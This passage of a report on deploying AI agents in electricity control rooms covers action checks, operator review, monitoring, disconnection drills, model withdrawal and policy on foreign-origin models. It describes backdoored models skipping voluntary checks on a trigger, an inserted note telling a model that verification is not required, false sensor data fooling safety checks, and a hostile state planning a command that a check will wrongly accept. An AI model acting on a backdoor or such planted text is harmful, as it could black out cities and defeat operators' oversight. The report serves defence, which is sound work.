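| Full power-flow calculation and a standard test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, after asking the solar equipment for its readings again | 94% | 3% |
| The same calculation with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same calculation with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
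| Independent meter readings and a partial trial of the action | 3.1% | 22% |

The last method reads four smart meters that the attacker does not control. It adds the predicted rise in voltage to each reading and rejects the request if any total is over the limit. Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to its limit, so the method would reject far fewer safe requests in ordinary use.

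The meters give better protection when the check keeps their readings separate from the overall estimate of the grid's state. When Xia mixed the four readings into that estimate, the false solar data largely outweighed them. Against attacks designed for each method, the check approved 78 percent of unsafe requests using the mixed estimate and 20 percent using the separate meter readings.

The separate check reached 20 percent only after Xia fixed a serious weakness. In one attack, the solar equipment falsely reported that it was already producing almost as much as it could. The program therefore calculated that removing the limit would barely change the voltage, and the check approved 87 percent of unsafe requests even when the meters reported correctly. Xia fixed this by calculating the change from the operator's own limits instead of the equipment's reports.

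Errors in the company's records can make a check against an independent meter fail, even without an attacker. When the records placed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases, the meter-based method still approved 12 percent of unsafe requests, partly because the records that describe the meters can contain the same mistake. For the two lines in Example B, the company could compare the EMS measurements with readings from a neighbouring company's equipment at the far end, as long as those readings arrive by a different route and somebody has checked both companies' labels.

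Unlike Rafy, Xia also tested real language models, three versions of Anthropic's Claude. Without a compulsory check, the models usually compared the estimate with the meters, and they caused no violation in 174 unsafe requests with false solar data. But when Xia inserted a note saying that verification was not required, the smallest model approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. With a compulsory check outside the agent, none of 261 unsafe requests with false solar data got through, including those with the note.

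In a further experiment, Xia gave two of the models the check as a tool. They used it in at least 93 percent of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations came from errors in the check itself. However, these models had no known backdoor, and a model with one could skip a voluntary check when its trigger appeared. Making the check compulsory prevents this and has little downside.

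### Rules about permission in a Greek digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a physical system that uses measurements from the real one. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant around a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The language model chooses from nine permitted tools, and a conventional program enforces four rules:

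- Only the permitted tools can run.
- The model can take only a fixed number of steps, normally five.
- Tools with effects beyond answering the question need an operator's approval.
- Every number in the results comes from the calculation programs, not from the model's own text.

All four rules held in 1,416 runs with four models from developers in France, the United States, China and Canada, even though the models' task completion rates varied between 90 and 94 percent. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the enforcing program, the French model carried out the restricted action without permission in all 45 runs that required approval. This is good evidence that a company can enforce such rules on a model it does not trust, whatever the model's country of origin.

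The rules control what the model may do, but an approved action could still be unsafe. The tools that needed approval in this system were a simulated line outage and two forecasts, so no run sent a command to a real breaker. A test program gave the approvals in place of a dispatcher. TwinGridShield calculates the physical effects of an action, which these rules don't do, and a control room would need both kinds of check.

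Even a number from a calculation program can be the wrong one. In 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong source or details, such as the neighbouring day, or the solar forecast instead of the wind forecast. The action check should therefore take its grid data directly from the EMS and independent meters, never from the agent.

For the same reason, the agent in Example B still needs the check even though it can already run a power-flow program. The agent chooses what to calculate and how to report the result. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), which describes a set of tests for such agents, calls their unsupported claims that an unsafe grid is secure "false-safe conclusions". *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares several research systems and finds that some call a power-flow program without explicitly checking the result before passing it on.

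### Voltage, the next failure and the order of steps

TwinGridShield's DC calculation treats every voltage as normal, so it could not have detected the high voltage that was the main danger in the Iberian blackout. Digital Substation reports that the voltage on Spain's 400-kilovolt network rose above 435 kilovolts during the cascade. An adequate check needs an AC power flow, which also calculates voltages and reactive power.

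Reactive power also uses some of a line's capacity. In the three-bus example, opening the line between the stations leaves 900 megawatts on the western line, which is acceptable under the DC calculation. If that line also carries 450 megavars of reactive power, its total loading is √(900² + 450²), or about 1,006 megavolt-amperes, which exceeds a limit of 1,000.

*Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) reports that the standard DC method gave large errors when a line went out of service on a 2,869-bus test grid. An order that might set off oscillations also needs a separate simulation of how the grid moves between states, because a power-flow calculation covers only the steady state.

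When an AC calculation finds no solution, the check should block the command. The Greek system similarly reports such a result as unavailable rather than as free of violations.

The check must also consider the next failure. Suppose the dispatcher has made the grid N-1 secure by asking a generator inside the city for 200 megawatts and reducing each distant station by 100, which leaves the western station producing 800 and the eastern one 200. N-1 security means that the loss of any one line cannot overload another, so a check like TwinGridShield's would let the agent open any of the three lines.

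Opening the line between the stations leaves 800 megawatts on the western line and 200 on the eastern one, both within their limits. But if the western line then fails, the western station is cut off and the city loses two-thirds of its supply. Before the agent opened the line, that power could have flowed through the eastern station instead. The check therefore has to simulate the command, then remove each remaining element in turn and recalculate the flows each time.

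Checking each proposal takes little time when the agent only drafts orders. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports about 12 milliseconds for each AC calculation on a 300-bus test grid, or roughly three seconds for all 268 relevant line failures. At that rate, 200 proposals a day would take about ten minutes of computing. A large European grid would take longer, but the company can run the calculations in parallel.

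It is riskier to skip the failures that a quick approximate calculation predicts to be harmless. On a heavily loaded grid with 1,354 buses, Manoharan found that 33.5 percent of the skipped failures caused an overload, and adding a 10 percent margin did not help. Manoharan's method fully calculates a random sample of the failures and uses the results to decide which others it can skip. This avoided 29 to 75 percent of the calculations and kept the overload rate among the skipped failures low. But the method limits only the average rate, and an attacker needs only one skipped failure that causes an overload, so a control room with a few minutes to spare should fully calculate every failure.

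Control rooms already have much of the software needed for this check. American transmission operators must assess the grid, including possible failures, at least every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that oversee American grid reliability, lists the limitations of protection systems among the inputs to that assessment. In the earlier example, the relay wrongly tripped at 900 megawatts on a line rated for 1,000, so the check should use 900 as that line's limit. The check should also run again when the dispatcher issues the order, because the grid may have changed since the agent drafted it.

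The sequence of steps in a switching order can determine whether the order is safe. If the dispatcher redispatches the 200 megawatts and then opens the line from the east to the city, the western line carries exactly 1,000 megawatts. If she opens the line first, the western line carries 1,200 until the generators respond. The check has to calculate every intermediate state as well as the final one.

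Checking separate commands against the same snapshot can also miss a danger they create together. After the redispatch, opening either the line between the stations or the line from the east to the city passes the basic check, but opening both disconnects the eastern station. The program must check the second command against the grid as it will be after the first.

Some checks replace an unsafe command instead of blocking it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes one that searches for a safe action with the fewest changes from the original, to preserve the controller's intent. That is sensible when the unsafe command is an ordinary error. If a backdoor produced the command, blocking it is safer, because the company should not try to preserve an attacker's intent.

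### Limits on size, speed and combined effect

Unlike all these calculations, a limit on the size of a change does not depend on a grid model that may be wrong. The company in Example B could reject any order from the agent that moves more than 200 megawatts, and any set of orders that moves more than 400 megawatts in an hour. A very short program can check orders against these limits, and an engineer can read all of it. The dispatcher could still order a larger change that she had worked out herself.

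The program should add up increases and decreases without letting them cancel. If the agent raises generation in the north by 1,500 megawatts and lowers it in the south by 1,500, supply still matches demand, but the lines between the two regions may overload.

Limiting the rate of change gives people time to notice a mistake. At 20 megawatts a minute, a 200-megawatt order takes ten minutes, and the dispatcher can stop it halfway. Making the change in stages also tests the grid model. Xia's method first applies a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the measured effect with the prediction. If a quarter of a redispatch should reduce the flow on a line by 25 megawatts but reduces it by only 10, the dispatcher should stop and find out why. A breaker can't open partway, so for switching the company would instead limit the number of operations and require a pause after each.

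Even a small change can be unsafe. When voltage is close to its limit, a few more megawatts of solar power can push it over. The size limit therefore supplements the power-flow check but cannot replace it.

Neither protects against many plants changing output at once, as in the earlier example of sixty 50-megawatt plants, because each plant's check considers only its own change. The grid operator could set a combined limit for all plants that share a model. If the limit is a change of 300 megawatts in any ten minutes, each of the sixty plants gets a fixed share of 5 megawatts, which a simple device at the plant can enforce without communicating with the others. But a plant that needs to change its output by 20 megawatts then can't do so, even when the others aren't using their shares. A central program could reassign unused shares to it, but an attacker who controlled that program could raise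 the limits at all sixty plants at once. Each local device should therefore have its own fixed maximum and return to the 5-megawatt limit if it loses contact with the program.

Products with different names may contain the same model, so the grid operator needs the base-model entry from each plant's origin record to know which plants to count together. It should apply the same limit to plants that share a domestic model.

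## Operators, monitoring, fallback and removal

An order that passes every automated check can still be wrong, and the dispatcher is then the last person who can stop it. The earlier estimate for Example B was based on the assumption that she misses one dangerous draft in ten, but people who work with a usually reliable machine can miss a much larger share.

### Why people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flying task. Some also had a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students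 without it. When the aid's advice contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

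*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with a language model. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Those who received advice with errors planted in three of the cases scored 73 percent, and those who received sound advice scored 85 percent.

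The closest experiment to running a power grid is Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), in which 24 people supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. They checked its diagnoses too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to be the ones who checked least. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, but still not always enough.

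If the dispatcher accepted wrong drafts as often as the students did, she would miss 65 percent of them instead of 10 percent, and the earlier estimate of one accident in about 13,700 years would become one in about 2,100 years. She would probably do better than the students, who had nothing at stake. But she might also have worked with the agent for six months without seeing a bad draft, which could make her less careful.

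### What a real approval requires

The operator needs enough time to review each of the model's drafts. If a careful review takes four minutes, 200 drafts a day take 13 hours and 20 minutes, more than half the working time of a post staffed around the clock. A limit of eight drafts an hour would leave her 28 minutes of each hour for other work. If a draft needs an answer within 30 seconds, she cannot review it, and the company should instead use a procedure agreed in advance or conventional automation.

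She also needs data that did not come through the agent, so the agent's explanation of its own draft does not count. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. In Example B, the other sources are the EMS displays and, for a switching order, a call to the crew.

It may also help if the dispatcher thinks about the problem before she sees the AI's draft. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for instance by making their own decision first. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received an explanation with it, but people liked the most effective designs least. The company could ask the dispatcher to name the generator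 she would use, or the lines a crew is working on, before the draft appears. This takes extra time, so it makes sense only for switching orders and large redispatches.

The operator must be free to reject the AI model's drafts. If a supervisor asks for reasons only when she rejects a draft, she will learn to accept the drafts. The company should never set a target for how many she accepts, and if she has accepted 6,000 in a row, it should check whether she is still reading them.

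A second person should also approve orders that could kill someone or black out a city. But adding a colleague may achieve little by itself. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. The two dispatchers should therefore do different checks. The first reviews the draft against the EMS, while the second works from the outage schedule and telephones the crew's supervisor, without knowing what the first has decided. If each misses one dangerous draft in ten and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 100, but the figure stays close to one in ten if the second only glances at a draft that the first has signed.

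### What to record and watch

For each draft, the company should keep the full prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it called, the text it produced, and the time of the grid snapshot. It should also record the result of the action check, what the dispatcher did and how long she took, the hash of the weights, and the versions of the prompt and server software. At a generous one megabyte per draft, a year of records fills only 73 gigabytes, so the company can keep them for years. It should store them where the agent's account cannot alter them.

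Monitoring should separately count drafts the action check blocked, drafts the dispatcher rejected and requests the model declined to answer, because these refusals have different causes.

A program can look for unusual drafts, but most of its alarms will be false. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to understand how false alarms compare with the base rate of true ones. The agent makes 73,000 drafts a year, and at the earlier error rate about seven are wrong. Suppose the program flags 90 percent of the wrong drafts and 1 percent of the good ones. It would raise six or seven real alarms a year and about 730 false ones, and the dispatcher would soon ignore them all. An engineer should review these flags the next morning, and only drafts that break a definite limit should interrupt the dispatcher.

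To look for a backdoor, the engineer should compare rejection rates across dates, grid states, substations and languages. Suppose the dispatcher normally rejects 2 percent of drafts, but rejects 12 of the 200 that the agent wrote while grid frequency was low, instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce 12 or more rejections about once in 1,100 times. That is striking if the engineer checked only this condition, but if he checked 100, there was roughly a 9 percent chance that at least one would look this unusual by chance.

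Low frequency also makes the work harder, which might explain the extra mistakes. The engineer can test this by giving an offline copy of the model the same snapshots and changing one detail at a time, such as the date. Because the model's answers vary, he should run each version perhaps 50 times. If the agent writes unsafe drafts in 2 percent of runs with one date and 40 percent with another, harder work cannot explain the difference, because the grid data are the same. This test is weaker with a hosted model, since the supplier can see the test and may have changed the model in the meantime.

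A backdoor that acts only once leaves no pattern at a single company. If 40 companies use the agent at the earlier error rate, they should see about 0.8 wrong drafts a day in total. If twelve of them each saw one on the same evening, each might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. If the mistakes were independent, twelve or more would occur on the same day less than once in ten billion days, but nobody would notice the cluster unless the companies compared their error records.

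### Whom to tell

If a harmful order has gone out, the dispatcher first telephones the neighbouring control rooms, because the power will shift onto their lines. Reports to outside bodies can wait until the grid is stable.

The NIS2 directive requires a European transmission company to send its national authority or computer emergency team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due within a month of that notification. A bad draft that the dispatcher rejected would probably not count as significant, but NIS2 also lets companies report near misses voluntarily. The company should do so, because a near miss may be the only warning other users of the model get. It can also share the case through the European Energy Information Sharing and Analysis Centre, an industry membership body.

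In the United States, the reliability standard CIP-008 requires operators of covered systems to report a compromise within one hour of determining that it is reportable. Operators send these reports to CISA and to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns other utilities. Nuclear stations report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In July 2026 the US government opened another channel, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that will send utilities and other defenders prioritised warnings and fixes (S&P Global, 2026). It follows an executive order of 2 June that set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies to find and repair software vulnerabilities. A strange order drafted by an AI model is a different kind of problem, so a utility should not rely on Gold Eagle alone to pass on reports of it.

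The report should give the product's name, the base model's name and the hash of the weights, since other companies may have the same model under another name. It should describe the grid state and the fault without naming lines or substations.

The company normally tells the product's supplier at the same time. If the evidence points to deliberate sabotage by the developer, the company should tell the national authority first and let it decide when to approach the developer, because the developer could change a hosted model before anyone had examined it. CISA and ASD's ACSC say AI vendors should in turn disclose signs that a product can give improper advice or act inappropriately, as well as ordinary security flaws. The contract should set a deadline for these disclosures, such as 24 hours.

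### When to disconnect the agent

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. The agencies give no figures, so the ones below are only suggestions for Example B.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A file no longer matches its recorded hash | Disconnect at once |
| A draft would have endangered a crew | Disconnect until engineers have found the cause |
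| The action check blocks three drafts in an hour | Suspend for the rest of the shift |
| Another operator reports a fault in the same base model | Suspend until engineers have compared the two cases |
| Voltage or frequency leaves its normal range | Stop new drafts until the grid is steady |

At the earlier rates, a draft that would endanger a crew appears about once every 16 months, so the second rule would not disrupt work often.

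The last rule is debatable, because a dispatcher facing 1,000 alarms may want help more than ever. But she also has the least time to review a draft then, and the agent's tests covered such conditions least. A saboteur would also choose such a moment. The company could stop the agent from drafting orders but let it keep searching procedures.

Any dispatcher on duty should be able to disconnect the agent without asking permission, because a delay could kill someone, while a needless disconnection only creates some extra work. The company should reconnect the agent only if the operations manager and an engineer who has examined the evidence both agree. An attacker could provoke a disconnection when the grid is already under strain, so the control room must be able to operate without the agent at any hour.

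Since the agent in Example B can only draft, the dispatcher already controls the grid and merely has to stop using its work:

1. She unplugs the agent's network cable but leaves the machine running, so that investigators can examine its memory.
2. A colleague telephones every crew working under an order that the agent drafted and checks the order with them.
3. They cancel all drafts that nobody has issued.
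4. They write new orders with the EMS study tools and the company's written procedures.
5. The supervisor postpones maintenance outages that can wait, and calls in more staff if necessary.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. There is no well-tested rule for how often to practise, but a reasonable start is for each dispatcher to work one ordinary shift a month without the agent and do two unannounced drills a year on the training simulator. The monthly shifts also show how much time the agent saves. New dispatchers should learn to write orders by hand before they use the agent.

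### A timed drill for the evening peak

This drill uses the earlier example of a city with two lines that can each carry 1,000 megawatts. The city draws 960 megawatts at 17:30, and its demand rises by 4 megawatts a minute to 1,200 at 18:30. When demand is above 1,000 megawatts, the N-1 rule requires extra generation inside the city. The generator there is already running and can raise its output by 20 megawatts a minute.

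| Time | City demand (MW) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | 960 | The trainer disconnects the agent without warning |
| 17:32 | 968 | An alarm reports that drafts have stopped, and the dispatcher declares the agent out of service |
| 17:34 | 976 | Her colleague starts calling the crews |
| 17:40 | 1,000 | The grid reaches the point where it needs redispatch |
| 17:44 | 1,016 | She finishes her power-flow study, and her colleague checks it |
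| 17:46 | 1,024 | She issues the order, and the generator starts to raise its output |
| 17:47:30 | 1,030 | The generator has added 30 MW, and the grid is N-1 secure again |

The grid was without N-1 security for seven and a half minutes. If one line had failed at the worst moment, the other would have carried 1,024 megawatts, 2.4 percent over its limit. It could probably have withstood that load for a few minutes, because conductors heat up slowly.

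In a repeat of the drill, the generator is cold and needs 30 minutes' notice. The dispatcher issues the same order at 17:46, but the generator starts producing only at 18:16, when demand is already 1,144 megawatts. It catches up at 18:25. By then the grid has been insecure for 45 minutes, with a possible overload of 14 percent.

Issuing the order faster would not solve this. Even if the dispatcher prepared it in advance and issued it at 17:34, the generator would catch up only at 18:10. To be ready by 17:40, the generator needs its order by 17:10, 20 minutes before the agent failed. The company should therefore schedule slow generators from the day's forecast with its conventional tools, and let the agent suggest later adjustments. To reveal this problem, a drill would have to time the generator's response as well as the dispatcher's typing.

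### When the supplier or its government withdraws the model

A failure of this kind occurred in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived without details of the security concern at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time (11:21 p.m. on a Friday in Berlin).

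Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. A European control room that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it with almost no notice. The controls ended on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

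By then, Anthropic had changed Fable 5 by adding a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging requests. When a request is blocked, the service notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A request to draft a redispatch order might never trigger the classifier, but a request to write a program for a field controller could. The operator would have to repeat its tests before using Fable 5 again and log which model answered each request.

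The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic will let federal authorities test new models before release. This may make such surprises less common, but a government could still change its mind after a release.

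The reports about Beijing were accurate in substance, but early headlines were broader than the rules that followed. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who described meetings involving Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new export limits. The October draft, described earlier, confirmed that the government was preparing such limits. On 20 November the list was still a proposal, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

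The duty to register exports is already in force. The Beijing law firm JT&N explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that it covers exports already under way and the licensing of model weights for use abroad. Registration is not the same as a licence, but a foreign utility waiting for a private delivery of Chinese weights should still ask whether its supplier has registered.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft exempts ordinary access over a network but would treat installing a covered model on servers abroad as an export, although some installations could get an automatic licence. The draft would not cover weights that are already public. In October, ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models above the draft's limit of two trillion weights and none above its limit on training computation. A small document model like Example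 A's would therefore probably fall below the size limits, though the third threshold, a top-ten ranking, is vague enough to catch some smaller models.

Akin also lists a proposed ban on exporting high-performance agents used in critical information infrastructure. This could stop a Chinese company from selling a control-room agent abroad, but the ban may be narrower. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, describes it as covering agents that serve "key national information infrastructure", which may mean only China's own. Until the final text clarifies this, an operator should not plan on buying such an agent from China.

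| Event | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's government orders a suspension | Stops almost at once | Keeps running, but may lose updates and support |
| The developer changes the safeguards | Changes for every user | Stays the same until the operator installs a new version |
| China adopts its draft list | Ordinary network access continues, but a new installation on servers abroad may need a licence | Weights that are already public remain usable, but later versions may need a licence |
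| The developer goes bankrupt | May stop without notice | Keeps running without fixes |

A downloaded copy is therefore much less vulnerable to withdrawal, provided it does not have to contact its maker to check a licence. Without updates, though, it may fall behind in resisting prompt injection over the years.

Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so some products could have switched to one of them automatically. Automatic switching is convenient in an office, but a control room should turn it off, because the dispatcher would be reading drafts from a model that nobody had tested with her grid. If the company needs a substitute, it should test one beforehand, preferably from a developer in another jurisdiction.

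The fallback also has to last for weeks. Suppose 80 of the agent's 200 daily drafts lead to real orders, and each order takes 15 minutes to write by hand. The control room then needs 20 hours of work a day instead of the 13 hours and 20 minutes it spent on reviews. Those extra hours, nearly seven a day, require about one more dispatcher every day for 19 days. A company that has cut its staff because of the agent may not have a dispatcher to spare.

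### Removing a model and its work

Switching off the agent in Example B takes a minute, but removing every trace of its model may take months, because other products may also contain the model and material it wrote may still be in use.

The search starts with the origin records and a list of every system that contains AI or depends on one that does. The National Law Review advises companies that used the suspended models to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback settings in both test and live systems. For a downloaded model, staff can also search servers and backups for files with the same hash. To find quantised or fine-tuned copies, they should look for very large weight files and trace their origins. Suppliers have to search their own products. The company should keep one sealed, offline copy for investigators and delete the others.

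After removal, the company should check the model's past work. The logs should show which relay settings, controller programs and procedures it helped to write. Engineers have to recalculate every one of those settings without the model, and someone who did not work with it should review or rewrite the code. If the model contributed to 400 settings and each takes two hours to recalculate, four engineers need five weeks. They should start with the relays that would cut off the most customers if they tripped falsely. If the company suspects sabotage, it should not train a replacement on the old model's drafts, since the replacement could learn the same behaviour from them.

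A good fallback removes most of the pressure to replace an agent quickly. Dispatchers can work without one while the company tests a new agent properly and checks that it does not contain the same base model as the old one.

Removing a model is harder when it is built into equipment a plant needs to run. Suppose sixty 50-megawatt plants each need a new control system, and each replacement shuts the plant for two weeks. Replacing three at a time takes 40 weeks and keeps 150 megawatts out of service. Finishing in four weeks means shutting thirty plants at once, which takes 1,500 megawatts out of service. In winter, that could cause the shortage the removal was meant to prevent. Rushing the work could also introduce the same undetected fault into all sixty plants.

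Governments have accepted slow removals before. In 2020, Britain gave mobile phone companies until the end of 2027 to take Huawei's equipment out of their 5G networks. Deleting a model's weights is easier than replacing radio masts, but replacing a control system built around the model may not be.

While a plant waits its turn, its operator can cut the model's network connections, block it from sending commands, or limit each change it makes to a few megawatts. If the plant cannot run safely even with those restrictions, it should shut down without waiting its turn, and the grid operator should arrange other generation first.

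## Choosing between exclusion and conditional admission

An operator can still reject a foreign-origin model after tracing, testing and isolating it. It could refuse every model from named countries, apply the same safeguards to all models, or require stricter safeguards for foreign models as the possible harm grows. Nearly all public debate about these policies concerns transformers, batteries and inverters, because the August executive order is about grid equipment and does not mention AI models. Only some of the arguments about equipment also apply to model weights.

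### Excluding models from named countries

The first argument for exclusion is that testing cannot rule out a backdoor. Suppose a Chinese model would save a control room $100,000 a year, and a regional blackout would cost $10 billion. The saving outweighs the risk only if the model raises the yearly chance of a blackout by less than 1 in 100,000. No operator can show that, however many trials the model passes. Excluding the model removes the need to estimate this risk, and a purchasing department can apply the rule without hiring neural network specialists.

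The clearest advocates of excluding AI models are the two House committee chairmen whose November report recommended removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. SAFE, an American energy-security group, supports the executive order, but its position concerns equipment. In SAFE's *STATEMENT*, Danielle Russo, who runs the group's Center for Grid Security, calls protecting the grid from adversaries' high-risk equipment "an important and overdue step". She also wants a targeted, risk-based process, so she is not asking for a ban on everything from a named country.

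Much of the electricity industry thinks country of origin is the wrong test. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that stakeholders applauded the order's aim but objected to restrictions based on geography rather than function and capability. *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026) cites anonymous sources in the energy storage industry who said rules should follow technical risk. These sources have a commercial interest in which rules are adopted. China has roughly 80 percent of the world's capacity for making batteries and solar inverters, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Business Times' *Trump moves to ban some foreign energy equipment from US grid*.

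A ban on Chinese models would still leave a control room exposed to instructions hidden in documents, ordinary errors and a disloyal employee at a domestic developer. This is an argument for basing rules on a model's function instead of its origin, but such a rule works only if someone can determine what the model does. Inspection can often determine this for an inverter but not for a file of weights, so origin is a more useful clue for AI than for hardware. An operator that excludes some models can also keep all its other defences.

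Excluding foreign AI models should also cost less than excluding foreign equipment. *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* (Martucci, 2026) reports what the research firm BloombergNEF expects for storage projects. Lawyers cited in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* say compliance could make projects more expensive and slower to build. These problems arise because factories can make only a limited number of transformers and batteries. AI models can be copied without a factory, so a power station that rejects a Chinese model can download an American replacement in an afternoon, though testing it will take some weeks.

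The equipment costs apply again if the model is built into a control system that a plant needs to run. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) warns that disqualifying widely used equipment could put projects in default on their grid-connection and financing agreements. The order does not specify whether owners who have to replace installed equipment will be compensated. Excluding a model before installation is therefore much cheaper than excluding it afterwards. Deseret News (2026) suggests that early action helps with hardware too. Rocky Mountain Power, which serves Utah, apparently doesn't expect the order to raise its rates, because it began eliminating foreign security threats years ago.

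A rule that names countries also has to define what counts as coming from one. In an earlier Energy Department consultation on equipment, covered by Utility Dive's *Utilities to DOE*, the American Public Power Association called the concept of foreign ownership, control and influence "very broad". The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, asked which factors would count. Origin is harder to define for models because companies from different countries can train the same weights. Composer 2 has Chinese base weights and American fine-tuning, while DeepSeek's version of Llama has an American base and Chinese fine-tuning. A workable rule would exclude a model if a company in a named country trained any part of its weights, hosts it or can update it. It would allow a model that an American company had trained on a Chinese model's answers. A rule against any Chinese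 influence might exclude nearly every model, because developers everywhere train on text from the same internet.

### The same safeguards for every model

The blackout calculation applies equally to domestic models, because nobody can show that an American agent in an American control room adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk. The company therefore has to assume that any model might draft a harmful order at the worst possible moment. If the company's safeguards can handle such an order, the developer's nationality should hardly matter.

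Some test results support this view. In NRT-Bench's simulated nuclear control room, the same recorded attacks succeeded against a Chinese model and an American one in the same number of sessions. In the Greek digital twin, a conventional program enforced its rules on models from four countries without failure. Uniform safeguards also still work when a supplier has hidden or misunderstood its model's origin.

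The storage industry has asked for something similar for equipment. A source involved in the public comments on the order told Bonner, "We're all really comfortable with the standards that are used now." Many of those comments asked the government to keep the existing reliability standards, including CIP-013, which covers supply chains. But CIP-013 does not require anyone to ask who trained a model, so keeping the standards unchanged would leave a gap for AI, even though that gap hardly matters for an electrical transformer.

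Under a uniform policy, it is hard to decide how strict the safeguards should be. Safeguards designed for a trusted developer are too weak for a hostile one, but stricter ones would require a French operator to spend money defending itself against sabotage by a French company. Supporters of the policy can reply that a control room should have the stricter safeguards anyway, because a planted document can make even a trusted developer's model act against its user.

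That reply is convincing for most of the safeguards in Example B, including the action check and the one-way gateway. It fails for withdrawal, because only a substitute from another jurisdiction protects the company from a foreign government's order, and a policy that ignores origin cannot require one.

It also underestimates how a hostile state could combine a backdoor with stolen data. A state that can order a developer to plant a backdoor may also have hackers who steal grid data. It could learn from the data which line has a lower real rating than the one in the action check, then plan for the one command that the check will wrongly accept. This attack would be difficult with a published model, because the state would have to anticipate the weakness before training or find a trigger flexible enough to exploit it later. The state could instead try to plant an instruction in an outage note.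 The company can prevent that by keeping free text away from the agent, but it cannot filter out a behaviour that is already in the weights.

### Requirements that grow with the consequences

Under the remaining policy, requirements increase as a foreign model's output gets closer to equipment, so a model that edits job advertisements needs no extra safeguards. The executive order partly follows this approach. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that a prohibition requires the Energy Department to find one of the specified risks as well as a foreign link. Trey Lauderdale takes a comparable position on AI. He accepts that nuclear companies can host DeepSeek R1 internally but wants a rigorous review first. His company sells AI software to nuclear plants, so he is not a disinterested judge of a rival model.

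The policy directs effort where it is most useful. *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, by Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo, recommends this approach for equipment. With colleagues at the research organisation RAND, they analysed American import data from 2016 to 2025 for price spikes, shrinking supply and heavy reliance on one foreign source. They found, for instance, that a single supplier accounted for more than 95 percent of American imports of nuclear reactors in 2025, and the same was true of hydraulic turbines. They want the Energy Department to screen components in this way and then investigate the ones it flags. A flag shows that supply may be vulnerable, but it does not prove a shortage, and a dominant supplier may well be in a friendly country.

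The same method would need different data for AI, since model downloads do not appear in import statistics. A regulator could count the base models listed in utilities' origin records and first investigate the one used in the most control rooms. This would also reveal the common-mode risk from a domestic model that utilities had all bought under different names.

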